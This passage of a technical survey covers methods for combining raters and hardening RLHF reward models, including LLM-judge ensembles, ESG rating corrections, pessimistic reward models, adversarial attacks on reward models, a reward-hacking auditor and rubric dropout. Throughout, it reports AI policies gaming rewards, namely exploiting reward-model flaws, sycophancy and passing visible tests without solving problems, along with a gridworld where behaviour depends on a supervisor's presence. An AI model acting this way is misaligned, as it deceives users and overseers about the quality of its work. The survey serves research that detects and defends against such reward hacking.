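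Weighting judges by their confidence leads to the same choice as taking the unweighted mean, and gives that choice a slightly higher score. A judge whose average rating is 5.0 must have put all its probability on 5, so it counts as fully confident even if it is wrong.

None of the five rules picks the best output. The raters' scores for it have exactly the same variance as their scores for the output that one rater overrates, so a penalty for spread lowers both rewards equally, even though the spread for the best output comes from a rater who missed something good. The median would pick the best output here, with a score of 4.1, because the median of three scores ignores one outlier, whether it is too high or too low. The median fails when two of the three raters make the same mistake, and with only two raters it is the same as the mean.

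### Early results with cautious rules

Coste and colleagues used the design of the 2022 *Scaling Laws* study, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the reference. They built the ensemble from five much smaller reward models, trained on the same data with different random seeds. In one version, they reversed a quarter of the preference labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

With best-of-n, using up to 12,500 candidates, all three ensemble rules raised the final reference score over that of a single reward model, by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. These percentages are only a rough guide because a reward model's scale has no natural zero. The reference score never declined under the minimum or the spread penalty, but it did decline under the mean when the labels were noisy.

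Reinforcement learning was harder to control. The researchers used PPO, an older algorithm than GRPO. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the spread penalty reduced the late fall in the reference score but didn't remove it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 removed it without a notable loss in performance. With a single reward model, preventing the fall required a weight of 0.2, and the policy's final score was clearly lower.

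The mean seems to have done worse because the policy could still raise its reward with outputs that only some of the five models overrated. With noisy labels, the variance among the models' scores grew about 2.5-fold when PPO optimised the mean, but only by about 20% under the spread penalty.

These results probably overstate how well ensembles work. The same reference model supplied both the labels and the ground truth, so the test includes none of the mistakes that human raters share. Soon afterwards, Eisenstein and colleagues found the exploits described earlier, which worked against whole ensembles. Coste and colleagues also warn that taking the minimum score can reduce performance because it is so conservative.

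### Two language-model judges in one reward

In a study published in October 2026, Liu and colleagues used GRPO, without a KL penalty, to train Qwen3-4B-Base, a small language model, on medical and science questions. They first trained a policy with each of five judges alone, then combined judges in pairs. Each judge read a question's whole rubric and gave each answer one overall rating.

The table gives scores out of 100 on the English part of HealthBench. GPT-4o-mini graded the main results, and GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from a different family that was not used in training, regraded some of them.

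| Training judge or judges | Rule | Graded by GPT-4o-mini | Graded by GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | – | 25.7 | – |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | single | 29.6 | 28.5 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | single | 30.9 | 29.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | single | 32.2 | – |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | single | 33.8 | 33.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | single | 33.9 | 30.8 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | mean | 30.7 | – |
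| Gemini and DeepSeek | mean, dropping | 34.7 | 32.2 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini | mean, dropping | 29.5 | – |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini | confidence | 33.0 | – |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini | confidence, dropping | 36.4 | 35.5 |

A plain mean of Gemini's and DeepSeek's ratings gave a score of 30.7, lower than DeepSeek alone and well below the best single judge's 33.9. Dropping the answers on which the two ratings differed by more than 30% of the scale, about 5% of all answers, raised the score to 34.7. The best score, 36.4, came from combining DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, with confidence weighting and with answers dropped when the two disagreed.

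GPT-4o-mini was the test grader and, in some runs, also a training judge, so its mistakes could have raised both the reward and the test score. The regrading suggests that they did. Under the new grader, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini alone lost 3.1 points and one trained with the related GPT-4o lost 5.0 (from 33.5 to 28.5), while the policy trained with DeepSeek alone lost only 0.6.

Under the new grader, the best combination was still ahead of DeepSeek alone, by 2.3 points. The Gemini and DeepSeek pair with dropping fell a point behind DeepSeek alone. Dropping 5% of answers therefore fixed a poor average, but it didn't clearly make that pair better than its stronger member.

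It is uncertain how much dropping helps, because the scores vary more than the rules can easily explain. On a sample of 1,000 HealthBench questions, the Gemini and DeepSeek pair scored as follows.

| Share of answers dropped | Score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 31.4 |
| 2% | 27.3 |
| 5% | 33.0 |
| 9% | 30.1 |
| 14% | 25.1 |

It's hard to see why dropping 2% of answers would hurt if dropping 5% helps. A small change to confidence weighting had an even larger effect. When the researchers measured confidence by the probability of the judge's most probable rating instead of by the variance, the score of the DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini pair fell from 33.6 to 21.4, below the untrained model. Yet the two measures are often close. A judge that puts 90% on one rating and 10% on the next has a confidence of 0.90 by probability and 0.92 by variance.

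Chance differences between training runs probably explain part of this. The researchers report repeated runs only for their science test, and their confidence intervals for HealthBench don't account for differences between runs. Choosing the best of several thresholds on the test questions also tends to inflate the winning score, an effect called the winner's curse. For the best combination, though, the researchers chose the threshold on half of HealthBench, and the combination scored 36.2 on the other half, so that choice explains little of its lead.

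The science test, GPQA Diamond, has difficult multiple-choice questions with known answers, so the grading doesn't depend on any judge's preferences. The best combination averaged 41.2% over five training runs, compared with 40.6% for the best single judge and 36.3% for the mean of Gemini and DeepSeek. The 0.6-point lead over the best single judge isn't statistically significant. This time the rule dropped about 24% of answers.

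### What the dropping rule removes

To find out why judges disagreed, Liu and colleagues examined 25,600 training answers from four further runs that paired GPT-4o-mini with a newer DeepSeek model. The rule dropped a quarter of these answers, and GPT-4o-mini had given the higher rating in 99.6% of those cases. Most of this disagreement therefore came from one judge being more lenient than the other. If GPT-4o-mini had rated every answer higher by the same amount, the rule would have dropped answers because of a harmless offset.

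But some of the leniency depends on the answer. One question is whether doctors may override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow to her mother. The rubric requires a clear statement that they should not, but the policy's conclusion was that overriding the refusal can be justified. GPT-4o-mini gave the answer 4.99 out of 5 and DeepSeek gave it 1.96.

Confidence weighting can't correct this mistake. An average rating of 4.99 allows almost no variance, so GPT-4o-mini's confidence must be at least 0.96. The combined rating is then about 3.5 or higher, whatever DeepSeek's confidence. Dropping the answer removes it from the update. Taking the minimum of the two ratings would give it a reward of 1.96, which would normally discourage similar answers.

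Using a second judge only to identify disputed answers added little. When GPT-4o-mini alone supplied the reward and DeepSeek only helped decide which answers to drop, the HealthBench score was 34.2, compared with 33.9 when no answers were dropped.

The best combination of judges cost $4.46 in fees for a training run, while GPT-4o as a single judge cost $18.42 and gave a worse policy. But HealthBench mostly rewards what an answer contains, and training lengthened the answers under several of the single judges, so the gains don't show that people would prefer the new policy's answers.

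### Using one agency's rating to correct another's

Researchers can sometimes estimate how noisy each agency's company ratings are and correct for the noise. Berg, Koelbel and colleagues (2022), in *ESG Confusion and Stock Returns*, did this for seven agencies' ratings of 1,297 companies between 2015 and 2020. They were studying how ESG performance relates to stock returns, a relationship that an ordinary regression underestimates if the ratings are noisy.

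Suppose agency 1's score is $s_1 = q + e_1$, where $q$ is the company's true performance and $e_1$ is noise. If the true effect of $q$ on the return $r$ is $\beta$, a regression of returns on the score gives

$$\beta\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(q)}{\operatorname{Var}(q)+\operatorname{Var}(e_1)}$$

on average. With as much noise as signal, the estimate is half the true effect. A second agency's score, $s_2 = q + e_2$, can fix this by serving as an instrument, a variable related to the noisy one only through the quantity of interest. If the two agencies' errors are unrelated to each other, to performance and to returns, then

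$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(r,\,s_2)}{\operatorname{Cov}(s_1,\,s_2)} = \frac{\beta\operatorname{Var}(q)}{\operatorname{Var}(q)} = \beta$$

The noise disappears from the denominator because only true performance makes the two scores move together. (The correction leaves out a separate problem, such as good management raising both ESG performance and returns.)

The correction increased the estimated effect by a median factor of 2.1 across the agencies and return periods studied. For MSCI's rating and next month's returns, it exactly doubled the estimate, which implies that noise makes up half of the variance in that rating.

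The correction's weak point is its assumption that the agencies' errors are unrelated. If two agencies fill in missing data in the same way, their errors are correlated, so the denominator is too large and the correction is incomplete. Berg and colleagues therefore tested whether different sets of agencies gave the same estimate, and removed agencies until they did. Moody's failed as an instrument in most of the return regressions. An error that affected all the agencies in the same way could still pass this test, because every set of instruments would produce the same wrong estimate.

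The procedure also produces a corrected rating, which predicts one agency's score from the others' and gives the noisier ones less weight. Under the same assumptions, this prediction is the best linear estimate of the company's performance from the other ratings. It is already shrunk towards the average, which corrects for the optimizer's curse. The difference matters in practice, since only 46% of the companies in the lowest fifth of the original ratings stayed there after the correction. (The paper's introduction describes 46% as the share that moved, but its chart shows that they stayed.)

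Averaging the ratings is less reliable than the instrument method. In a simulation with a true effect of 0.5, the instrument method gave estimates between 0.518 and 0.537 at every noise level tested. The average did worse than agency 1's rating alone when that rating was accurate, because it mixed in two noisier ones. Principal component analysis, which weights the ratings so that their combination varies as much as possible, never beat the average, because noise makes a rating vary more and so increases its weight.

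A reward based on a corrected rating depends on weights estimated from past ratings. If companies learn which agencies carry the most weight and cater to them, those agencies' errors will grow and the old weights will be wrong.

### Portfolio rules for several agencies

Zhang and colleagues, whose trading reward appeared at the start, found that no single agency's scores consistently produced the best risk-adjusted return over twelve test periods. They proposed four ways to combine the scores: the mean, the median, the first principal component, and a weighted sum of the worst and best scores. The weighted sum lets an investor choose how pessimistic to be by setting the weight on the worst score, from 0, which gives the maximum score, to 1, which gives the minimum.

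All of these rules need scales that run in the same direction. Sustainalytics' risk score is lower for better companies, so Berg and colleagues reversed it. In Zhang and colleagues' data, the Sustainalytics and MSCI ratings have a correlation of −0.34. This could reflect real disagreement, but an unreversed scale could also produce a negative correlation. If the scale wasn't reversed, averaging the ratings would partly cancel the information in both.

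Cesarone, Martino and colleagues (2023), in *Managing ESG Ratings Disagreement in Sustainable Portfolio Selection*, apply caution to the whole portfolio instead of to each company. They rescale four agencies' ratings so that 0 is the best company and 1 the worst, then calculate the portfolio's score from each agency, $s^i(x)$, where $x$ lists the portfolio weights. The rule chooses the portfolio that minimises

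$$\text{variance of return} - \text{expected return} + \text{sum of the } k \text{ worst scores } s^i(x)$$

Only the harshest agency counts when $k=1$, while all four count equally, as in a mean, when $k=4$. Values in between are still cautious, but less so than $k=1$. The problem has a standard mathematical form, so ordinary software can solve it quickly.

Applying the worst-score rule to the whole portfolio, rather than to each company, can change which companies it picks. Suppose one company scores 0.1 with the first agency and 0.7 with the second, another scores 0.7 and 0.1, and a third scores 0.35 with both. Judged company by company, the third wins. But a portfolio split equally between the other two scores 0.4 with both agencies, so the portfolio rule prefers it. The portfolio can hold companies that one agency scores very low, as long as it also holds enough that the same agency scores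 high.

Cesarone and colleagues report that their method outperformed the alternatives they tested on later European and US market data. But they measured risk and return, so the result doesn't show that the portfolio held companies with better conduct.

### What both raters reward and what only one rewards

People who want a high rating may also respond to how raters differ. Rudkin (2026), in *Fund Competition under Conflicting ESG Rating Methodologies*, models two investment funds that adjust their portfolios to attract investors, who look at ratings from two agencies. A fund can put effort $x$ into changes that both agencies reward, or effort $r$ into changes that raise one agency's score and lower the other's:

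$$s_1 = \gamma x + \delta r, \qquad s_2 = \gamma x - \delta r, \qquad \gamma = \sqrt{1-\Delta/2}, \quad \delta = \sqrt{\Delta/2}$$

Here $\Delta$ measures how much the agencies' methods differ, from 0 if they use the same method to 1 if their methods are unrelated. The more effort of either kind a fund makes, the more that effort costs per unit. Each fund has some loyal investors who lean towards one agency, and both funds compete for other investors who, on average, lean towards neither.

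The table works out the solution with Rudkin's illustrative parameters, in the version of the model with fixed fees.

| Difference in method ($\Delta$) | Common effort | One-sided effort | Score from the favoured agency | Score from the other agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.234 | 0.023 | 0.233 | 0.223 |
| 0.5 | 0.208 | 0.053 | 0.206 | 0.154 |
| 0.9 | 0.178 | 0.070 | 0.179 | 0.085 |

As the agencies' methods diverge, funds put less effort into improvements that raise both scores and three times as much into pleasing one agency. Even that agency's score falls, because effort on shared improvements now raises both scores by less, and the extra effort to please one agency doesn't make up for it.

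Averaging the two scores gives a reward of $\gamma x$, so one-sided effort earns nothing. Taking their minimum gives $\gamma x - \delta|r|$, so one-sided effort of either kind lowers the reward. Both rules steer all the effort towards what the agencies share. In the model, this common effort helps the environment or society only if the shared direction also points towards a real improvement. If both agencies mainly reward well-written policies, combining their scores gives companies and funds a stronger reason to produce such policies.

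### The cost of caution when raters value different things

In Rudkin's model, one-sided effort also has a benefit. When investors have different priorities, funds that specialise can serve each group better than funds that all hold the same compromise. Convergence between the agencies' methods weakens this matching, but in the model it raises overall welfare when society values the common improvement enough. Rudkin did not fit the model's parameters to data.

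The same problem affects cautious rewards. Suppose one rater scores emissions and another scores working conditions, both from 0 to 10. One company gets 9 for emissions and 4 for working conditions, and another gets 6 for each. The minimum and the spread penalty both favour the second company, and a rule that excludes companies whose scores differ by more than 30% of the scale would drop the first. An investor who cares mainly about emissions would choose the wrong company under any of these rules, even though neither rater made a mistake. The minimum suits an investor who won't accept poor performance on either measure.

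A trainer should therefore take the minimum score or penalise spread only across raters meant to measure the same quality. For example, the trainer can combine several emissions ratings in one of these ways, then weigh the result against working conditions according to what the user wants. With rubric judges, the trainer would combine the judges' scores separately for each criterion, although Liu and colleagues' judges gave only one overall rating per answer.

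Raters may also differ because one of them knows more. Among the policies trained with a single judge, the one trained with DeepSeek did best on emergency referrals and the one trained with GPT-4o-mini did best on expressing uncertainty. The best combination beat both in all seven areas of HealthBench, so dropping disputed answers apparently did little harm overall. But Liu and colleagues warn that this rule may discard dangerous answers when only one judge notices the danger. The update then does nothing to discourage those answers. Taking the minimum score would discourage them, which is a reason to use the minimum for safety criteria even where it would be too strict for the rest of the rubric.

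## Training a reward model on ratings that cannot be extended

A trainer can combine raters only if they can all score new outputs. Often the trainer has only a file of past ratings, such as PRISM's comparisons or an agency's table, and has to fit a reward model to it.

A reward model trained on a fixed set of ratings can be accurate on the rated items but badly wrong about the new outputs that a policy finds. The trainer can't get those outputs rated, but can correct the old ratings, add artificial examples, or change how the reward model treats unfamiliar outputs.

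### Separating quality from the rater

A rater's overall generosity is harmless when the same rater grades every candidate for a prompt. But in a table where different raters graded different items, an average answer graded by a lenient rater can score higher than a good answer graded by a strict one, and a reward model fitted to those scores will favour whatever the lenient rater happened to grade.

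Educational testing has a standard correction, the many-facet Rasch model, which *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies to ratings of summaries from 1 to 5. For rater $r$ grading summary $i$ on dimension $d$, it sets

$$\log\frac{P(\text{rating}=c+1)}{P(\text{rating}=c)} = \theta_i - \rho_r - \delta_d - t_c$$

where $\theta_i$ is the summary's quality, $\rho_r$ the rater's severity, $\delta_d$ the difficulty of scoring well on that dimension, and $t_c$ the difficulty of moving from $c$ to $c+1$. Suppose $\theta_i - \delta_d - t_c$ is 1. A rater with a severity of −0.5 then chooses the higher of the two neighbouring ratings 82% of the time, and a rater with a severity of 0.5 does so 62% of the time. Fitting the model gives an estimate of $\theta_i$ that a trainer can use in place of the summary's average rating.

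The file has to record who gave each rating, and the raters' items have to overlap. If two raters are not linked by shared items, either directly or through other raters, it is impossible to tell whether one was stricter or got worse items.

The correction can be large for LLM judges. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) had twelve judges grade the same student essays. On the 0–1000 scale of Brazil's national school exam, the strictest and most lenient judges differed by 219 points. On another set of essays, the judges' severities spanned 15 to 33% of the score range, while two trained people differed by about 1%.

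Raters differ in more than severity. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) fitted Rasch models to nine language models' ratings of hate speech. The language models also differed from human raters in how they used the scale, how much the order of the questions affected them, and how sensitive they were to which group a post targeted. A single severity number can't correct for a rater who is strict about posts targeting one group and lenient about posts targeting another.

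Comparisons avoid the severity problem because a rater's strictness applies to both answers. However, some raters pick the better answer more reliably than others. Liu, Shi and Sun describe a common extension of the Bradley–Terry–Luce model that multiplies the difference in reward by each rater's reliability $\beta$. If one answer is better by one point, a rater with $\beta = 2$ prefers it 88% of the time and one with $\beta = 0.2$ only 55% of the time. Fitting the reward model this way gives less weight to unreliable raters.

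A rater who often disagrees with the others may have different values rather than be inattentive. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) separates lapses of attention from differences in interpretation, and from cases where a rater finds two options reasonable but is allowed to select only one. This separation assumes that all raters make errors at the same rate. Even if the separation were perfect, the trainer would still have to decide whether the reward should represent the average rater, one group of raters or each user individually.

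None of these corrections removes an error that all the raters share. The Rasch model has only one term for each item, $\theta_i$, so that term includes both the target quality and the shared error.

### Breaking links with irrelevant features

If the longer answer won in 80% of the rated pairs, a reward model can predict 80% of them correctly by counting words. In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) try to prevent this without new ratings by reusing answers from other prompts. For each prompt, they combine its two answers with four answers to two other prompts. These six answers form 15 pairs, one of which people have already compared. In eight pairs, only one answer fits the prompt, so they label it the winner. In the remaining six, neither answer fits, so they label the pair a tie.

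Length now predicts the preferred answer less well, because an answer to the wrong question loses even when it is longer. The labels depend on the assumption that even the losing answer in the original pair is acceptable for its own prompt.

The augmented data raised a reward model's accuracy from 80.6% to 84.2% on RewardBench, a set of comparisons with known winners. The gain was larger in the policies trained with the two reward models. The policy's win rate rose from 33.5% to 52.5% on AlpacaEval 2, which uses a language model to compare answers and corrects the score for length.

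Liu, Xiong and colleagues also offer a proof that the added pairs remove any effect of such features on the label, but this doesn't guarantee that the fitted model ignores those features. A reward model could score every off-topic answer 0 and every on-topic answer 10 plus a bonus for length. It would fit all 14 added pairs and still reward length whenever both answers are on topic, which is the case that matters most for a policy that answers the question.

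A more direct remedy is to train on pairs of answers that differ in quality but are otherwise roughly the same. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025), a language model lists the qualities that should matter for a question, such as factual accuracy. It then rewrites an answer to improve or worsen one of these qualities while changing as little else as possible. For the question about South Africa's president, a rewrite might keep the winning answer's length and hedging but name the wrong person. A reward model that relies on length or hedging can't distinguish the two answers.

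Rewrites can still change irrelevant features by accident, for example by making an answer longer as well as clearer. The researchers therefore also place each pair of answers under an unrelated question and label it a tie. The method improved average accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.4% and accuracy on safety questions by up to 13.2%. It also improved best-of-n results on several tests as n increased, which is better evidence of resistance to exploitation than accuracy on fixed pairs.

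The new labels come from the language model that writes the pairs, not from the original raters, so the trainer has in effect added another fixed rater. If that model overvalues confident prose, the reward model will learn to overvalue it too.

### Scoring unfamiliar items low

Engineers face a similar problem in offline optimisation, where they must use a table of past designs and their measured performance to propose a better design without further tests. The conservative objective models method fits a model to the table, searches for designs that the model scores highly, and trains it to lower those scores relative to the scores of measured designs. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) does something similar for language models. It fine-tunes an ordinary reward model to be pessimistic about the policy that would exploit it most, then optimises the final policy without a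 KL penalty.

A simpler approach is to subtract a penalty for uncertainty from each score. But Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, note that an ordinary reward model outputs one number and gives no principled measure of its uncertainty. They propose a model that predicts a distribution over rewards. When the training objective has a KL penalty with weight $\tau$, the pessimistic reward is

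$$\tilde r(x,y) = -\tau \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-r/\tau}\right]$$

Suppose a familiar answer is certain to have a reward of 0.6, while an unfamiliar one is equally likely to have a reward of 1.0 or 0.4, an average of 0.7. The unfamiliar answer's pessimistic reward is 0.66 when $\tau = 1$, which ranks it above the familiar answer, but only 0.47 when $\tau = 0.1$, which ranks it below. A very large $\tau$ gives the mean, a very small one gives the worst case, and the spread penalty approximates the results in between. These are three of the rules for combining raters, applied to a single model's uncertainty.

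Distance from the rated data can also measure uncertainty. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) analyses a reward model that scores an answer as $\theta^\top h$, where $h$ lists the answer's features. Many values of $\theta$ fit the ratings about equally well, and the pessimistic score uses the worst of them. If the plausible values form an ellipsoid around the best estimate $\hat\theta$, that score is

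$$\hat\theta^\top h - \gamma\sqrt{h^\top \Sigma^{-1} h}$$

Here $\Sigma$ measures how much the rated pairs varied in each direction, and $\gamma$ sets the level of caution. If the pairs contain 100 times as much information about one direction as about another, the penalty for a step of the same size is a tenth as large in the better-known direction.

This helps when an irrelevant feature always accompanied quality in the ratings. If every longer answer was also better, the pairs contain no information about long, poor answers or short, excellent ones. The penalty is equally large for each, so the policy learns to avoid both.

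For best-of-n, Yu and colleagues train one network to imitate another on typical answers, then use its imitation error on a new answer as a measure of unfamiliarity and subtract it from the reward. They analyse a simplified setting where the reward model is exactly right about the features that determine quality and wrong only about irrelevant ones. They prove that, in this setting, the answer chosen with the penalty is better than the one chosen by ordinary best-of-n, by an amount that grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{\log n}$.

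### What a pessimism guarantee requires

Guarantees for pessimistic methods follow from a short argument. Let $J(\pi)$ be the true average quality of policy $\pi$, and let $L(\pi)$ be a lower bound on it calculated from the ratings. The trainer picks the policy $\hat\pi$ with the highest lower bound. For any other policy $\pi$,

$$J(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; L(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; L(\pi) \;=\; J(\pi) - \left[J(\pi) - L(\pi)\right]$$

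The chosen policy can therefore be worse than $\pi$ by at most the gap between $\pi$'s quality and $\pi$'s lower bound. Uncertainty about the many bad policies does not increase this limit. In this made-up example, a trainer chooses among three policies.

| Policy | True quality | Reward model's estimate | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar style | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| New and better style | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
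| Exploit | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.15 |

Maximising the lower bound instead of the plain estimate leads to the familiar style rather than the exploit. The familiar style falls 0.20 short of the best policy, which is within the best policy's gap of 0.40.

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* proves that its method produces a good policy if the ratings cover some high-quality policy well. If they cover only mediocre policies, the theorem guarantees just that the result won't be much worse than those. The paper measures coverage with a standard coefficient, which compares how wrong a candidate reward function can be about a policy's outputs with how wrong it is on the rated pairs. The coefficient is infinite if some function fits every rated pair perfectly but misjudges the policy's outputs.

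The theorem also assumes that the model can represent the true reward and that the ratings reflect it. A mistake common in the rated data gets a narrow margin of uncertainty, so pessimism hardly penalises it.

Uncertainty estimates can also be uninformative. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) compared the disagreement between two reward models with the score of a larger reference model. The correlation was −0.05 on ordinary answers, so penalising disagreement would mostly have added noise. It was −0.70 on answers from a deliberate attack, but partly because the attack searched for answers that one of the two models scored very low.

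### Training against outputs the model overrates

That attack is part of a method called Adv-RM, which finds the reward model's mistakes and adds them to its training data. Bukharin and colleagues train an attacking policy on the reward

$$R_{\text{attack}} = \begin{cases} R_1 - \lambda R_2 & \text{if } R_1 > T \\ R_1 - C & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $R_1$ is the score from the model under attack, $R_2$ the score from a second reward model, and $T$ the average score of ordinary answers to the prompt. The constant $C$ keeps the second case below the first. The attacker therefore looks for answers that the first model scores above average and the second scores very low.

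The attack worked on large public reward models. Human annotators confirmed that Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model had scored the worse answer higher in 100% of sampled cases, the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model in 83%, and the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron model in 79%. Skywork's model gave high scores to answers that repeated the prompt. The smaller Nemotron model gave them to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the larger one gave them to answers without punctuation.

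With no rater to label new training pairs, a rule labels an ordinary answer with an above-average score the winner and the attacker's answer the loser. Adding about 1,000 such pairs over two rounds let policy training continue two to three times as long before quality declined. Peak quality improved only slightly, and the whole process took 672 GPU hours instead of 224. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the final policy worse, perhaps because the attacks were too similar.

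The rule labels answers correctly only if the attacker's answers are worse. If it had labelled the attacks on the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model, human annotators would have disagreed with its labels or seen no clear difference in about one case in six. The method also can't find an answer that both reward models overrate, because the attacker gets no reward for it.

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, take their labels from the original ratings. They train one policy on the human preferences and another on the same preferences reversed. As the first policy writes, they choose whichever of its most likely next words the reward model scores lowest, which should produce good answers with low scores. With the reversed policy they choose the word scored highest, which should produce bad answers with high scores. They do this for the 5% of rated pairs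 that the reward model fits best, keep the new answers that reverse its ranking, and retrain the reward model on them with the original order as the label.

The retrained model was on average more robust when the researchers padded, capitalised, repeated or misspelled parts of answers, and it was about as accurate on unaltered ones. But steering a policy towards odd wording can change whether its answer is good. The researchers used two language models to check for this and suggest a further round of human ratings where possible. The policy also learned what counts as good from the same ratings, so it repeats any mistake that the raters shared.

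A trainer can also leave the reward model alone and add a detector. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, train an attacker and an auditor against a frozen reward model. The auditor is a small classifier that reads the reward model's internal activations and estimates the probability $A$ that an answer is genuine. When a policy later trains, its reward is

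$$R \times A^{\gamma}$$

with $\gamma$ set to 2 or 3. The auditor gave genuine high-scoring answers an average probability of 0.89 and exploits 0.21. With $\gamma = 2$, the first keep about 80% of their reward and the second about 5%.

The genuine examples are preferred answers from the original data that also pass a task-specific check. To identify exploits, the method finds the direction from the rejected answer's activations to the preferred answer's in each rated pair. An attacker's answer counts as an exploit if it scores higher than the preferred answer but lies in a different direction.

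The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. Sycophancy means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees, and gaming means passing visible tests without solving the programming problem.

| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Gaming | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| Ordinary reward model | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
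| Average of several reward models | 49.8% | 66.9 | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 72.8 | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| Reward model retrained on the attacker's answers | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

The auditor did better than retraining the reward model on the same attacks. Beigi and colleagues say retraining is a one-time fix that a policy can eventually get around, while the auditor checks every answer. But they freeze the auditor too before the policy trains, so a policy could in principle learn to get around it. They expect the auditor to keep working because the attacker had already tried to evade it.

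The multiplication only works on positive scores. Multiplying a score of −2 by 0.04 raises it to −0.08, which would reward the exploit, so a trainer has to rescale the scores first. The auditor also needs the reward model's activations, which a commercial judge behind an interface doesn't expose. The auditor may also miss exploits that lie in the same direction as real preferences, including those that come from mistakes in the preference data.

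### Changing the criteria during training

A policy can exploit a rubric by finding an easy way to satisfy a criterion that appears in every update. Yang and colleagues therefore leave out a random part of the rubric at each step, which they call rubric dropout. All answers to the same prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them. The judge grades the whole rubric in one call anyway, so dropout requires no extra judging.

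The averages below cover steps 400 to 600, when the ordinary runs were already declining. The scores come from the stricter reference judge, and each entry gives the medical score followed by the science score.

| Model size | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 28.2 / 50.4 | 29.2 / 56.8 | 30.1 / 57.4 |
| 4 billion | 23.2 / 41.6 | 23.9 / 47.0 | 26.2 / 43.7 |
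| 1.7 billion | 16.3 / 34.4 | 18.0 / 36.8 | 16.3 / 37.8 |

Dropout mainly slowed the decline. The largest model's highest medical score was 31.5 with half the criteria dropped and 31.2 with none dropped. On science questions, that model still fell 16.4 points from its peak with dropout, compared with 21.5 without. Dropping 60% of the medical criteria gave a slightly worse result than dropping none.

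Randomly leaving out criteria makes the training signal noisier for answers that depend on one criterion, without changing which answers training favours on average. Suppose one answer beats its group by 4 points on a single criterion, and another by 1 point on each of four. If each criterion has a 50% chance of staying, both keep an average advantage of 2 points before GRPO rescales the scores, but the standard deviation is 2 for the first answer and 1 for the second. Yang and colleagues think this noise slows the learning of narrow tricks, but they offer this as an intuition and haven't shown that it is the cause.

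Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria all require clear organisation, independent dropout at 50% removes all three only one time in eight. Dropping similar criteria as a group removes all three half the time, and improved the reference score further at every model size. The opposite strategy, giving more weight to criteria on which the policy's answers differ, lowered the medical score to 27.0. Each condition had only one training run, so small differences between dropout rates may be due to chance.

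### Fitting the rubric to preferences or outcomes

A trainer can also learn the rubric from data. Kao and colleagues did this for images with only 256 preference pairs. A vision-language model proposes criteria that could explain people's choices and grades both images on each one. A sparse regression then keeps the most predictive criteria and weights them. People can read the rubric and delete a bad criterion, which they can't do with an ordinary reward model. But the rubric predicts what people preferred, so it will contain any consistent mistakes they made.

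Checked outcomes are a better target when they exist. In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) used records of AI agents doing customer-service tasks, where a program had checked whether each task succeeded. A language model repeatedly rewrote a judge's rubric to make the judge's verdicts agree better with these checks. The researchers then froze the rubric and tested it on other tasks.

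The judge with the new rubric passed 11.5% of failed attempts, compared with 17.3% for a judge with a generic rubric. That is a third fewer, although the paper calls it roughly half. The difference is only three attempts, too few to rule out chance. On a shopping task with graded outcomes, the new rubric ranked attempts somewhat better (a correlation of 0.41 against 0.37), but its scores were slightly further from the true ones. The study tested the rubric only for judging finished attempts. Training a policy against it would push the policy towards the failures that the judge still passes.

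### When freezing the reward model was enough

Elaborate defences are worth using only if a plain frozen reward model fails. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) tested such a model on four grid games and three simulated robots. Each task had a flaw in its live reward, such as a button that gave a robot arm 50 extra points. They fitted a reward model to early data in which the agent hadn't used the flaw, froze it, and continued to train the policy on the model's predictions.

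In five of the seven tasks, the average result matched that of a policy trained on the true reward. Freezing the reward model was protective in these tasks, because with further training it would have learned to reward the flaw.

The policy collapsed in a game called Absent Supervisor, where the shortest route crosses a forbidden square and the agent loses points for crossing it only if a supervisor is present. The supervisor was always present in the early data but absent half the time later, so the reward model had to score situations that were not in its early training data. Nine of ten runs finished with a lower score than the worst run trained on the true reward. The live reward was also low, which suggests that the model's predictions were wrong.

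In a game about watering tomatoes, a bucket makes every plant look watered. The policy's apparent reward rose while its true performance fell, because the frozen reward model scored what the agent saw. In one run with the four-legged robot Ant, the predicted reward rose far above anything the robot could earn, while its true performance collapsed. The average over ten runs hardly changed, so a researcher who looked only at averages would have missed this failure.

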